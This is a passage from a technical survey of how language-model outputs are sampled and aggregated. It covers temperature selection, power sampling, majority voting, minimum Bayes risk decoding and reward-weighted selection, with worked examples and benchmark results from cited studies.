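Measurements on mathematics problems fit this pattern. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* raised the temperature in steps of 0.1 and, at each step, kept sampling until five more samples changed the accuracy by less than the equivalent of one question. As the temperature rose, single samples became less accurate but the vote became more accurate, often peaking near T = 1. With fewer samples, the best temperature was lower. The paper speculates that the peak lies near 1 because developers usually train models at that temperature.

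Du and colleagues measured the accuracy of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on MATH, a set of competition problems, at different temperatures and sample counts. For any fixed number of samples, accuracy rose with temperature to a single broad peak and then declined. To compare models, they recorded the midpoint of the temperature range in which accuracy was within 2 points of the best. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the midpoint was lowest for the base model, which had only learned to predict text, higher for the version trained to follow instructions, and highest for the version trained on mathematics problems. The midpoint changed little beyond 32 samples, so they used 128 for the rest of the study.

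Du and colleagues advise a temperature of about 0.5 to 0.7 for general models and 0.9 to 1.1 for models tuned to the task. They base this on a correlation across models between the midpoint of a model's best temperature range and the average entropy of the tokens it generates for the task. The correlation was −0.895 on MATH and −0.777 on MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems. They treat high entropy as a sign that the task is far from the model's training. Part of the correlation may arise simply because a model that is already nearly certain of each token needs a higher temperature to produce the same variety.

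Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, can repeat the same answer even more often. In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) drew eight samples for each of 100 problems. The duplicate-answer rate was 58.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B at a low temperature and 83.3% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. Lowering the temperature of such a model can make even single answers less accurate. On MATH500, lowering T from 1 to 0.25 reduced the single-sample accuracy of DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL from 49.2% to 41.2%, but raised that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B without reinforcement learning from 49.6% to 69.0%.

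### Choosing a temperature without knowing the answers

The obvious way to find the best temperature is to try several on questions with known answers. Du and colleagues developed a method, called TURN, that needs only the questions:

1. Pick a question at random and draw one sample at each of the temperatures 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on.
2. Compute the average entropy of the tokens in each sample.
3. Repeat with other questions and average the results at each temperature.
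4. Take the logarithm of these averages and find the lowest temperature at which the curve changes from bending downwards to bending upwards. Use that temperature for a majority vote, and add 0.1 for best-of-N.

For example, suppose the average entropy is 0.20 at T = 0.4, and then 0.24, 0.27, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.80 as T rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. The successive steps multiply the entropy by 1.20, 1.13, 1.11, 1.33 and 2.00. The logarithm of the entropy bends upwards at T = 0.7, where these factors start to grow.

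The text starts to go wrong at the temperature where entropy suddenly rises. A higher temperature also raises entropy directly, by making the token probabilities more even, so Du and colleagues separated the two effects. They held the text fixed to the model's greedy output and measured entropy along it at high temperatures. Entropy stayed low, so the sudden rise must come from the text the model writes at those temperatures, where one bad token makes the next more likely.

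They built a toy model of this process with 10 proper tokens and 30,000 improper ones, whose scores are about 10 points lower. If the gap is exactly 10 points, the chance of drawing an improper token is 0.0006% at T = 0.5, 0.2% at T = 0.7 and 12% at T = 1. After an improper token, the error rate p rises to 1 − (1 − p)². After a proper token it falls to p², though never below its starting value. In simulations, the toy model's entropy rose slowly and then shot up, as it does in real models.

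Du and colleagues tested TURN with 128 samples per question, using a majority vote on 200 MATH problems and best-of-N on 100 MBPP problems. They scored MBPP programs with unit tests, so best-of-N succeeded whenever any sample was correct. The table gives the points lost relative to each model's best temperature, averaged over 13 models on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | T = 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | TURN |
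|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, majority vote | 8.6 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| MBPP, best-of-N | 22.5 | 10.7 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 0.6 |

TURN chose a temperature with accuracy within 2 points of the best for 12 of the 13 models on MATH and 11 of 13 on MBPP. A fixed temperature of 0.7 also did so for 12 models on MATH, and a fixed 0.9 for 12 on MBPP. TURN's gain in accuracy over a good fixed temperature is therefore small, and half a point on 200 problems is a single problem. Its advantage is that it needs no labelled answers and few samples. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, estimating the curve from 40 samples per temperature lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points on average.

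The extra 0.1 for best-of-N comes from MATH, where the average midpoint was 0.78 for best-of-N and 0.68 for voting. Bad samples do less harm in best-of-N because one correct sample can be enough. Leaving out the extra 0.1 raised the average loss on MBPP to 1.1 points.

### Changing the temperature as the samples arrive

TURN sets one temperature for a whole task, but some questions may need more variety than others. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* adjusts the temperature for each question based on the votes so far. The method draws five samples and computes the gap between the vote shares of the top two answers. If the gap is small, it lowers the temperature by 0.1 so that the votes concentrate. If the gap is large, it raises the temperature by 0.1 to look for a better answer. It then samples until it has used half its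 budget, adjusts the temperature once more, and draws the rest. All the samples vote together, so the result estimates a mixture of answer distributions at up to three temperatures.

The threshold between a small and a large lead is 1.16/√N, and the temperature stays the same when the lead is within 0.05 of it. With N = 20, the threshold is 0.26. It comes from a test, at the 5% level, of whether the leading answer is truly ahead. The derivation treats the two vote shares as independent, although a vote for one answer is a vote that the other doesn't get. When only two answers are in play and nearly tied, the correct threshold is about 1.64/√N, so the rule counts some leads as large when they are too small to pass a correct test.

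The paper tested the rule on 15 small models with GSM8K and MATH, starting from each of ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0. The rule helped mainly when the starting temperature was poor. With 40 samples from Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, accuracy averaged over the starting temperatures rose from 62.5% to 64.3%, but accuracy from the best one rose only from 67.4% to 67.6%. Across all the models and budgets, the average rose by at most 2.2 points.

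A model can also learn to set its own temperature. Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization*, attached a small neural network to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and left the language model itself unchanged. The network reads the model's internal state and gives a probability to each temperature on a short list, either once per response or before every token. To train it, they generated several responses to a prompt at temperatures drawn from the network, then scored them with a reward model or, for mathematics, by checking the answer. The network then minimises

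−log σ(β log P(T⁺) − β log P(T⁻))

where T⁺ stands for the temperatures used in the best response, T⁻ for those in the worst, σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the network gives more probability to the temperatures behind good responses.

The network learned to use low temperatures for mathematics, high ones for stories, and mostly intermediate ones for general requests. For stories in which every sentence had to begin with "Ab", its temperature averaged 0.21 on the first token of each sentence, where the rule applied, and 0.55 on the other tokens.

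Learning a temperature for each token improved voting only slightly. On GSM8K, a vote over eight samples scored 87.95% with learned temperatures and 87.46% at the best fixed temperature, a difference of about six of the benchmark's 1,319 test problems. For single answers, the learned temperatures scored 80.51%, below the 81.59% of greedy decoding. The network was trained only on whether single responses were correct, and one trained on the result of the vote might set different temperatures.

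### Sharpening whole texts

Power sampling sharpens the probability of the complete text instead of each token choice. If the model writes text y with probability p(y), power sampling writes it with probability

p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α

where the sum runs over all possible texts and α is a number above 1. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, point out that power sampling does this division once, over whole texts, whereas temperature sampling rescales the probabilities at every token.

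Ji and colleagues prove that the two methods differ by one factor per token. Under power sampling, the next token v has a probability proportional to

p(v)^α × ζ(v)

where ζ(v) is the sum of p(r)^α over every possible continuation r after v. The first part, p(v)^α, is ordinary sampling at T = 1/α. The factor ζ(v) is large if the model would continue confidently after v and small if its probability would spread over many continuations. For the first token in the X, Y, Z example, α = 8 gives:

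| First token | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 1/8 | ζ | Probability under power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.0008 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.017 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.33 |

Under power sampling, the answer distribution becomes X 0.14, Y 0.48 and Z 0.37, whereas at T = 1/8 it is X 0.73, Y 0.11 and Z 0.15. A vote over many samples returns Z at T = 1, X at T = 1/8, and Y under power sampling once α passes about 5.8. As α grows further, all the probability moves to the most probable text, which ends in Y.

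Favouring confident continuations can make single answers better. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a model asked for 2 + 2 starts by guessing with probability 0.6 and by planning with probability 0.4. It is right 55% of the time after a guess and 95% of the time after a plan, so an ordinary sample is right 71% of the time. Sampling at T = 0.25 raises the chance of guessing to 84% and lifts accuracy only to 74%. Power sampling with α = 4 is right 86% of the time.

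No program can sum over all possible texts, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution by revising a draft. Their sampler adds text in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block it makes ten attempts at revision, each time choosing a random position and rewriting everything after it at T = 1/α. If x is the current text and x′ the rewritten one, it accepts the change with probability

min(1, [p(x′)^α q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α q(x′ | x)])

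where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. This is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which converges to the target distribution after enough steps. For a typical answer to a MATH500 problem, it generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

With α = 4, Karan and Du obtained large gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, judging one final answer per question:

| Benchmark | T = 1 | T = 0.25 | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
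|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| HumanEval (Python programming) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

Lowering the temperature gives most of the improvement over T = 1. Power sampling scored 1.5 to 14.7 points higher than T = 0.25 across three models and these three benchmarks. Karan and Du also found that power sampling's samples stay varied. As N grew, its pass@N kept rising to match the original model's, while the pass@N of the model trained by reinforcement learning levelled off.

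Later samplers reach similar accuracy with less delay. Ji and colleagues estimate ζ by trying out several continuations of each promising token, which makes their method up to ten times faster. Azizi and colleagues generate many candidate texts in parallel at T = 1/α and give each a weight, which they multiply at every token by the sum of p(v)^α over the vocabulary. They regularly copy candidates with high weights and drop those with low weights. In the X, Y, Z example, the weights after the second token are the values in the ζ column, because the text ends there. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Azizi and colleagues' method took 1.46 times as long as ordinary sampling and scored 76.1%, while the Metropolis–Hastings version took 18 times as long in their tests.

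Ji and colleagues also compared one answer from their power sampler with a majority vote over 16 ordinary samples. Power sampling scored higher in eight of the nine combinations of a benchmark and a model not trained with reinforcement learning, though by less than 1.5 points in three of them. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, where the vote scored 78.9% and power sampling 75.8%.

### Why power sampling can spoil a vote

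Power sampling and voting both help, but Yang and colleagues reported in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (August 2026) that voting over power samples lowered accuracy in seven of nine settings. They drew eight samples per problem at T = 1 from three models and aggregated the same samples in different ways. To imitate power sampling with α = 4, they weighted each sample's vote by p(y)³, because the samples already appear in proportion to p(y). For programs, which rarely match exactly, they picked the response most typical of the group.

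| Benchmark | Model | One sample | Plain vote | Power-weighted vote | Repaired weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveAoPSBench (olympiad-level mathematics) | Nemotron-4B | 21.5% | 34.1% | 15.7% | 33.1% |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2% | 64.7% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| | Ministral-8B | 44.2% | 50.2% | 46.4% | 51.6% |
| PHYSICS (university physics) | Nemotron-4B | 18.9% | 23.9% | 16.9% | 23.6% |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4% | 72.9% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
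| | Ministral-8B | 36.0% | 43.2% | 39.3% | 43.7% |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | Nemotron-4B | 17.5% | 24.4% | 22.5% | 24.6% |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 34.4% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 37.7% |
| | Ministral-8B | 29.1% | 33.4% | 34.8% | 34.9% |

The largest loss, 18.5 points for Nemotron on LiveAoPSBench, left the weighted vote below the accuracy of a single sample.

One reason power sampling can hurt majority voting, according to Yang and colleagues, is that it favors individually likely texts, while a vote depends on the total probability of the texts behind each answer. Suppose the correct answer comes from two texts with probability 0.2 each, a wrong answer comes from one text with probability 0.3, and thousands of unlikely texts share the rest. At α = 2 the unlikely texts have almost no probability left. The correct answer rises from 0.40 to 0.47, so a single sample is more often right, but the wrong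 answer rises from 0.30 to 0.53 and now wins the vote. Similarly, in one of their real settings, the average probability of a correct answer rose from 0.433 to 0.464, while its average lead over the strongest wrong answer fell from 0.132 to −0.072.

The other reason is that one value of α has very different effects on different questions. At α = 4, if the log-probabilities of two samples differ by 0.1, their weights differ by a factor of 1.35. If they differ by 5, which is not much for a chain of several thousand tokens, the factor is about 3.3 million. One sample then decides the vote, and the method becomes best-of-8 with the model's probability as the score.

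Their repair, SoftSat, ignores the size of these differences and uses only the order. It ranks the samples by probability, so that u runs from 1/8 for the least probable to 1 for the most probable, and computes

s(u) = 1 − (1 − min(u/0.75, 1))²

The weight is proportional to exp(s(u)), so it levels off for the top samples, and a lower limit keeps the weights of the bottom ones from falling too far. With eight samples, the weights run from 0.75 to about 1.15. Three votes from the least probable samples still outweigh two from the most probable. The repaired method is therefore close to a plain vote with a rule for breaking ties, and it scored between 1.0 point below and 1.5 points above the plain vote. It beat the plain vote in five settings, tied in one and lost in three.

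The experiment reweighted eight ordinary samples instead of drawing new ones by power sampling. This is a weakness because eight samples at T = 1 may include few of the texts that a true power sampler would produce. When Yang and colleagues tested whether weighting can replace repeated sampling, the two methods gave the same answer on 1,113 of 1,118 questions. But the candidates they weighted came from the sampler of Azizi and colleagues, so they were already closer to the power distribution.

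Voting over true power samples can do well. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, choose α separately for each question and take a majority vote over the samples drawn at that value. They first tried five values of α on 20 MATH500 problems. The best value varied by problem, and using α = 4 for all of them scored 17 points lower on average than using the best value for each.

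They also prove when sharpening helps a single answer. If P is the chance that one sample is correct, then

dP/dα = P(1 − P)δ

where δ is the average log-probability of the correct texts minus that of the incorrect ones, both under the current distribution. If Z is correct in the X, Y, Z example, δ is −0.23 at α = 1, because three of the four routes to Z are less probable than the routes to X and Y. Raising α to 2 accordingly lowers the probability of Z from 0.61 to 0.56.

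A program can't compute δ without knowing which samples are correct, so Xiao and colleagues use agreement between samples. Their program draws a batch, records the share of the other samples that match each answer, and checks whether samples with more matches also have higher probability. It raises α for the next batch if they do and lowers it if they have lower probability.

This rule scored 81.4% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, against 74.8% for Karan and Du's sampler with a fixed α. Across three models without reinforcement learning and three benchmarks, it scored best or tied for best among the sampling methods in five of nine cases. The figures for the fixed-α methods come from single answers, so some of the gain may come from the vote and not from adapting α. Like voting, the rule can also fail when most samples share a wrong answer. If those samples are also the more probable ones,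 it raises α and makes that answer harder to outvote.

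## What does each aggregator optimise?

Suppose a question has a numerical answer, and five samples give 2, 2, 3, 10 and 13. A majority vote returns 2, the median is 3 and the mean is 6. A *loss* is a function that gives the penalty for returning one answer when another is correct. Each of these three outputs is the best one under a different loss, so choosing an aggregator amounts to choosing a loss.

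We treat each of the five samples as equally likely to be the correct answer and add up a possible output's loss against all five. Exact-match loss is 0 for the correct answer and 1 for any other. Absolute error is the distance to the correct answer, and squared error is the square of that distance.

| Output | Exact match | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 20 | 186 |
| 3 | 4 | 19 | 151 |
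| 6 | 5 | 22 | 106 |
| 10 | 4 | 26 | 186 |
| 13 | 4 | 35 | 351 |

Exact-match error is lowest at the most frequent answer, because that answer differs from the fewest samples. Absolute error is lowest at the median. Raising the output slightly moves it closer to every sample above it and further from every sample below, so the total error keeps falling until half the samples lie on each side. Squared error is lowest where its derivative with respect to the output a, 2Σᵢ(a − yᵢ), is zero, which happens when a is the mean of the samples yᵢ.

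The appropriate loss depends on how bad each mistake is. If the answer to an arithmetic problem is 2, then 3 is as wrong as 13, so exact match fits. For an estimate of how many days a repair will take, a close answer is still useful, so absolute error fits better.

No sample gave the answer 6. If the output has to be one of the samples, 3 has the lowest total squared error, at 151. Picking 3 is *selecting* and computing 6 is *synthesising*. Exact match gives no reason to synthesise, since an answer that no sample gave matches none of them. No formula gives the mean of five paragraphs, so most aggregators for text select. Others build a new text, either word by word or by asking a model to write it.

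### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

The same reasoning works for any outputs that a loss can compare. *Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding* returns the output with the lowest expected loss under the model's distribution:

ŷ = argmin over y′ of Σ_y p(y) L(y, y′)

Here p(y) is the probability of text y given the prompt, and L(y, y′) is the loss from returning y′ when y is correct. The sum is the *risk* of y′. Many researchers instead maximise the expected value of a *utility* G, which is the loss with its sign reversed. A measure of similarity between two texts can serve as a utility.

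The formula uses the model's own probabilities as the probabilities of being correct, so a different loss can't fix the answer when nearly every sample makes the same mistake.

In practice, both the sum and the search for the best output use samples:

ŷ = argmax over y′ in C of (1/|E|) Σ_{y in E} G(y, y′)

The *candidate set* C holds the texts the rule may return, and the *evidence set* E holds the texts it compares them with. One batch of samples often serves as both. Separate sets can work better because the evidence should represent everything the model might write, while the candidates only need to include good outputs. The number of comparisons is the product of the two sizes, so 256 candidates and 256 evidence samples need 65,536 comparisons.

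Self-consistency is the MBR rule in which G(y, y′) is 1 if y and y′ end in the same answer and 0 otherwise. The average of G over the evidence is the share of samples that end in the same answer as y′, which is highest when y′ ends in the majority-vote answer. With unlimited samples, the risk of an answer is 1 minus its total probability.

If G is 1 when the two texts are identical and 0 otherwise, the expected utility of y′ is p(y′), and the rule returns the most probable text. Greedy decoding and beam search approximate that text, so they target a loss that treats every text except the correct one as equally bad. A translation that differs from the correct one by a single article gets the same penalty as a blank page.

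### When similarity changes the choice

Suppose five samples summarise an email. Two say "The meeting is cancelled", and the other three are different sentences about a new date. A simple measure of the similarity between two sentences is twice the number of words they share, divided by their total number of words.

| Candidate | Samples that match exactly | Average similarity to the five samples |
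|---|---|---|
| The meeting is cancelled | 2 | 0.68 |
| The meeting was moved to Friday | 1 | 0.69 |
| The meeting has moved to Friday | 1 | 0.69 |
| The meeting is moved to Friday | 1 | 0.77 |

The last sentence shares three words with each copy of the first, which gives 6/10 = 0.6 twice. It shares five words with each of its paraphrases, which gives 10/12 = 0.83 twice, and it scores 1 against itself. The average is 0.77. Exact match returns "cancelled", because the three samples about Friday are worded differently and count as separate answers. Similarity returns a sentence about Friday, the date that three of the five samples give. But that sentence beats its paraphrases only because it shares the word "is" with the sentence about cancelling, and that word has nothing to do with the date.

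The two rules agree when one output has at least half of the probability and the loss is a *metric*. A metric is symmetric, and the direct distance between two texts is never longer than the distance by way of a third. One example is the edit distance, the smallest number of words to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other.

To see why, let w be the output with probability of at least one half and v any rival. If w is correct, returning v adds L(w, v) to the loss. If something else is correct, returning v reduces the loss by at most L(w, v). The risk of v minus the risk of w is therefore at least (2p(w) − 1) L(w, v), which isn't negative. The same argument applies to a vote if we treat the samples as the distribution. With samples of 2, 2, 2, 10 and 14, the vote and the median both return 2. The mean, which minimises squared error, is 6. The argument doesn't cover the mean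 because squared error isn't a metric.

### From speech recognition to translation

Speech researchers met this problem in the 1990s. Their systems returned the most probable sentence, but the researchers graded them by word error rate, which is the word-level edit distance from the correct transcript divided by the number of words in that transcript. *Explicit Word Error Minimization in N-best List Rescoring* (Stolcke, Konig and Weintraub, 1997) showed that the most probable sentence isn't always the one with the fewest expected word errors, and gave an algorithm that minimises expected word errors instead. *LVCSR rescoring with modified loss functions* (Goel, Byrne and Khudanpur, 1998) extended the approach to a general loss.

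*Finding consensus in speech recognition* (Mangu, Brill and Stolcke, 2000) gives an example in which the speaker said "I'm doing fine". The recogniser's most probable sentence, "I do inside", had probability 0.16 and got every word wrong. "By doing fine" had probability 0.11 and got one word wrong. The probability of a word in a given position is the total probability of all the sentences with that word there. This is 0.45 for "by", 0.49 for "doing" and 0.28 for "fine", so "By doing fine" has 1.22 correct words on average, compared with 0.79 for "I do inside".

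Mangu and colleagues used these numbers to build a sentence instead of selecting the best one from a list. They aligned all the recogniser's candidate sentences and took the most probable word at each position, so the result may not be any of the candidates. This helps when errors are scattered. If every sample of a 100-word transcript has about ten wrong words in different places, selecting any one sample leaves about ten errors, but voting on each word removes most of them.

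The gains in speech recognition were small. *On the relation of Bayes Risk, Word Error, and Word Posteriors in ASR* (Schlüter, Nussbaum-Thom and Ney, 2010) compared choosing the most probable sentence with choosing the one that had the lowest expected edit distance among 10,000 candidates. On readings from the Wall Street Journal, the second rule lowered the word error rate from 3.95% to 3.78%. One sentence had at least half the probability in 76.6% of the segments, so the two rules had to agree there. In Spanish recordings from the European Parliament, which had longer segments, that share was 28.9%, and the error rate fell from 9.63% to 9.49%.

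Kumar and Byrne (2004) brought the method to translation in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*. They defined losses that compared word strings, word alignments and grammatical structure, and found that they could tune a Chinese-to-English system to a particular loss.

Neural translation strengthened the case for MBR decoding, because the most probable output is often empty. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found this for more than half of the sentences in an English-to-German test set. Beam search produced reasonable translations partly because it usually missed the most probable output, even with 100 beams.

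*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) found the same for 57.7% of sentences with a Chinese-to-English model and for 70.7% of prompts with LLaMA-7B, an early open-weight model from Meta. For two versions of LLaMA-7B tuned to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%.

Yoshida and colleagues show that even a perfectly trained model can have this problem. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and a small share ε of the training examples contain one of ten bad texts instead. Each good abstract has probability (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰ and each bad text has probability ε/10, so the bad texts become the most probable outputs once ε passes about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. A model that learned these probabilities exactly would almost never sample a bad text, but an exact search for the most probable output would return one. With only 20 good abstracts, ε would have to exceed one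 third for this to happen. This fits their observation that LLaMA-7B's most probable output was usually empty for open-ended requests, and that most prompts with a non-empty one asked for a single fact.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, measured how thinly translation models spread their probability. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from models translating between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali. On text similar to the training data, the distinct translations among each sentence's samples together covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the probability on average, depending on the language pair, and much less on other text. Samples also matched human translations in length and word choice better than beam search outputs did. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the models had learned a reasonable distribution but that its most probable translation represents it poorly.

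Similarity scoring avoids the empty translation because samples are rarely empty and an empty text resembles none of the others. Fixing the output length also avoids it. When Yoshida and colleagues fixed the length at values up to 12 tokens, the most probable text of each length was nearly always fluent and relevant, provided the length allowed a full sentence.

### Four design choices

In *It's MBR All the Way Down*, Bertsch, Xie and colleagues identify four choices that define an MBR method: the candidates, the evidence, the utility, and the distribution that weights the evidence. Self-consistency uses exact match on the answer as its utility, and usually uses the same samples as both candidates and evidence.

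To test the choice of utility, they drew 30 evidence samples at T = 1 and 30 candidates at T = 0.5 from a model trained to summarise news articles. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. BERTScore compares the words using a neural network's representations of them, and BEER is a translation metric.

| Method | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.98 | 88.04 |
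| Beam search, 5 beams | 43.16 | 87.82 |
| MBR with ROUGE-1 as the utility | 46.89 | 88.41 |
| MBR with BEER | 46.31 | 88.38 |
| MBR with BERTScore | 46.04 | 88.68 |

MBR decoding beat greedy decoding and beam search with every utility, even on the metric it wasn't maximising. An earlier study with the same model and benchmark had found that MBR decoding with BEER did worse than beam search. That study's candidates were its evidence samples plus a few outputs from other decoding rules. Bertsch and colleagues attribute the difference to their own better candidates, sampled at T = 0.5.

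Some utilities also depend on which text counts as the candidate. BLEU, a common translation metric, mainly measures the share of a candidate's word sequences that also occur in the reference, so swapping the two texts changes the score. In *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) scored texts in both directions and varied the weight of each direction in 12 translation settings. The best weighting depended much more on the metric than on the language or dataset.

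The fourth choice, the distribution, is the least intuitive. Beam search often works better with a correction for the model's bias towards short outputs, so Bertsch and colleagues tried a similar correction in MBR decoding by giving longer evidence samples more weight. With 50 candidates and 50 evidence samples, this lowered ROUGE-1 on the news summaries from 47.70 to 44.29. On Romanian-to-English translation it lowered BLEU from 33.56 to 31.14, below the 33.21 of plain beam search. Reweighting makes the estimate depend on a few samples, which may explain the lower scores.

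Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation*, changed the distribution in another way, by removing duplicates from the evidence and weighting each remaining text by its probability under the model. In their example, five samples contain "But telling the truth is not a crime" twice and "However, telling the truth is not a crime" twice, but the model gives the first sentence probability 0.3 and the second 0.1. Counting gives the two sentences equal weight, while the new method gives the first three times the weight of the second.

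Jinnai and colleagues prove that these weights are closer to the model's distribution than the counts are in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. They also report better results than ordinary MBR decoding on several tasks. But if samples almost never repeat, as with long texts, removing duplicates changes almost nothing, and the weights favour texts that sampling already favoured. The method then approximates power sampling with α = 2 and may have the same problems with voting.

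The evidence can also come from more than one model. In *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) combined outputs from several versions of a model with different weights, to allow for uncertainty about the right weights. The method worked better when the versions' predictions differed more.

### What a metric rewards

If G is also the grading metric, MBR decoding will raise the grade, but the output may not be better. *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) measured this with M2M100, a small translation model, on English-to-German translation. Each run used 256 candidates and 256 evidence samples, and every result was graded with six metrics: BLEU, BERTScore, chrF, which counts shared character sequences, and BLEURT, COMET and COMETKiwi, which are neural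 networks trained on human ratings. COMETKiwi doesn't need a human reference translation. The table shows the change from a baseline that used the same sampling method without MBR decoding.

| Metric used as G | BLEU | chrF | BLEURT | COMET | BERTScore | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| chrF | +0.1 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +0.6 | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| BLEURT | −1.4 | −0.1 | +7.4 | +2.0 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
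| COMET | −0.5 | +0.5 | +3.3 | +8.0 | +0.9 | +4.9 |
| BERTScore | 0.0 | +1.0 | +0.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 | −0.1 |

Each metric rose most when it served as the utility. Soetedjo and colleagues call this overfitting, but the evidence for real improvement differs by utility. With COMET as the utility, every metric except BLEU rose, so some of the gain is probably genuine. With BLEU as the utility, all three metrics trained on human ratings fell slightly. The number of evidence samples also mattered more for some utilities than others. With only four samples, using BLEU as the utility lowered the BLEU score by 1.7 points, while using COMET raised the COMET score by 7.2.

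Bertsch and colleagues review several studies of the biases that outputs inherit from the metric. MBR decoding with BLEU favours short sentences. A likely reason is that a candidate can raise its share of matching word sequences by leaving out words on which the samples disagree, and BLEU's penalty for short outputs doesn't fully offset the gain.

With COMET as the utility, translations contain more wrong names and numbers, because the metric is barely sensitive to them. Suppose 70% of the samples contain "Friday" and 30% contain "Monday", and the metric gives a similarity of 0.99 to two translations that differ only in the day. The expected utility is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.997 for "Friday" and 0.993 for "Monday". A vote on the day alone would favour Friday by 40 percentage points, but slightly smoother phrasing in a "Monday" translation can overturn a lead of 0.004.

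Human judgements show the same problem. Freitag and colleagues found in 2023 that people preferred a different MBR setting from the one with the highest metric score. Soetedjo and colleagues graded their translations only with automatic metrics, so their table can't show which utility gives the best translations.

Their remedy starts from the table of similarities between every candidate and every evidence sample. Singular value decomposition rewrites this table as a sum of simpler tables, ordered from the strongest pattern to the weakest. They add together only the strongest few and choose the candidate with the highest average in the resulting table. They report gains on metrics other than the utility, mostly when the utility was a neural metric. But a bias that affects all the comparisons alike would be part of the strongest pattern, so this method probably can't remove it.

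### Adding a reward model

The rules so far score an output only by comparing it with other samples. Best-of-N instead uses only a *reward model*, a network trained to score outputs. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues, 2025) combines sample comparisons with a reward model by changing the distribution in the MBR formula.

They look for the distribution q with the highest average reward, minus β times its KL divergence from a reference model. The reference can be the model that generated the samples or a different one. The solution gives text y a probability proportional to

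p_R(y) exp(R(y)/β)

where p_R(y) is its probability under the reference model and R(y) is its reward. The samples come from the generating model's distribution p instead, so the method corrects for this by giving each one the weight

w(y) = (p_R(y) / p(y)) exp(R(y)/β)

and returns the candidate with the highest weighted average similarity to the samples. If the reference is the generating model itself, the fraction equals 1 and only the reward matters.

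On the bike question, suppose three samples answer 40 with a reward of 0.6 each and two answer 25 with a reward of 0.8 each. At β = 0.1, the extra 0.2 of reward multiplies a sample's weight by e² ≈ 7.4, so 25 wins by 14.8 to 3. At β = 1, it multiplies the weight by only 1.22, so 40 wins by 3 to 2.44. The two answers tie at β ≈ 0.49. As β grows, the method approaches plain MBR decoding, and as β approaches 0, it returns the sample with the highest reward, as best-of-N does.

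Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues tested the method on MATH-500 and HumanEval with models of up to 14 billion parameters, using reward models that score each step of a solution. They compared it with best-of-N, plain MBR decoding and a vote weighted by reward. No baseline was best everywhere, but the new method usually matched or slightly beat the best one for each pair of generator and reward model. This is partly because they tuned β on a separate set of problems. For the smallest Qwen model, whose reward model was much stronger than the generator, they chose β = 0.001. A sample with a reward 0.01 higher then gets about 22,000 times the weight, so the method is almost the same as best-of-N, which was the better baseline for that pair.

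The method can also determine how many samples to draw. A sample with reward R has weight exp((R − 1)/β), which is at most 1 because the highest possible reward is 1, and sampling stops when the total weight reaches a target. At β = 0.1, a solution with a reward of 0.95 has weight 0.61 and one with a reward of 0.7 has weight 0.05. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a matching reward model, the method stopped after one sample on all but the hardest 15% of MATH-500 problems. On HumanEval, the reward model had been trained on mathematics and gave code very low scores, so the method drew far more samples than it needed.

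All the reported experiments used the generating model as its own reference. Early trials with a stronger reference model showed no large advantage, so there is little evidence yet that the reference term helps.

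## Do weighted votes and scores beat a plain count?

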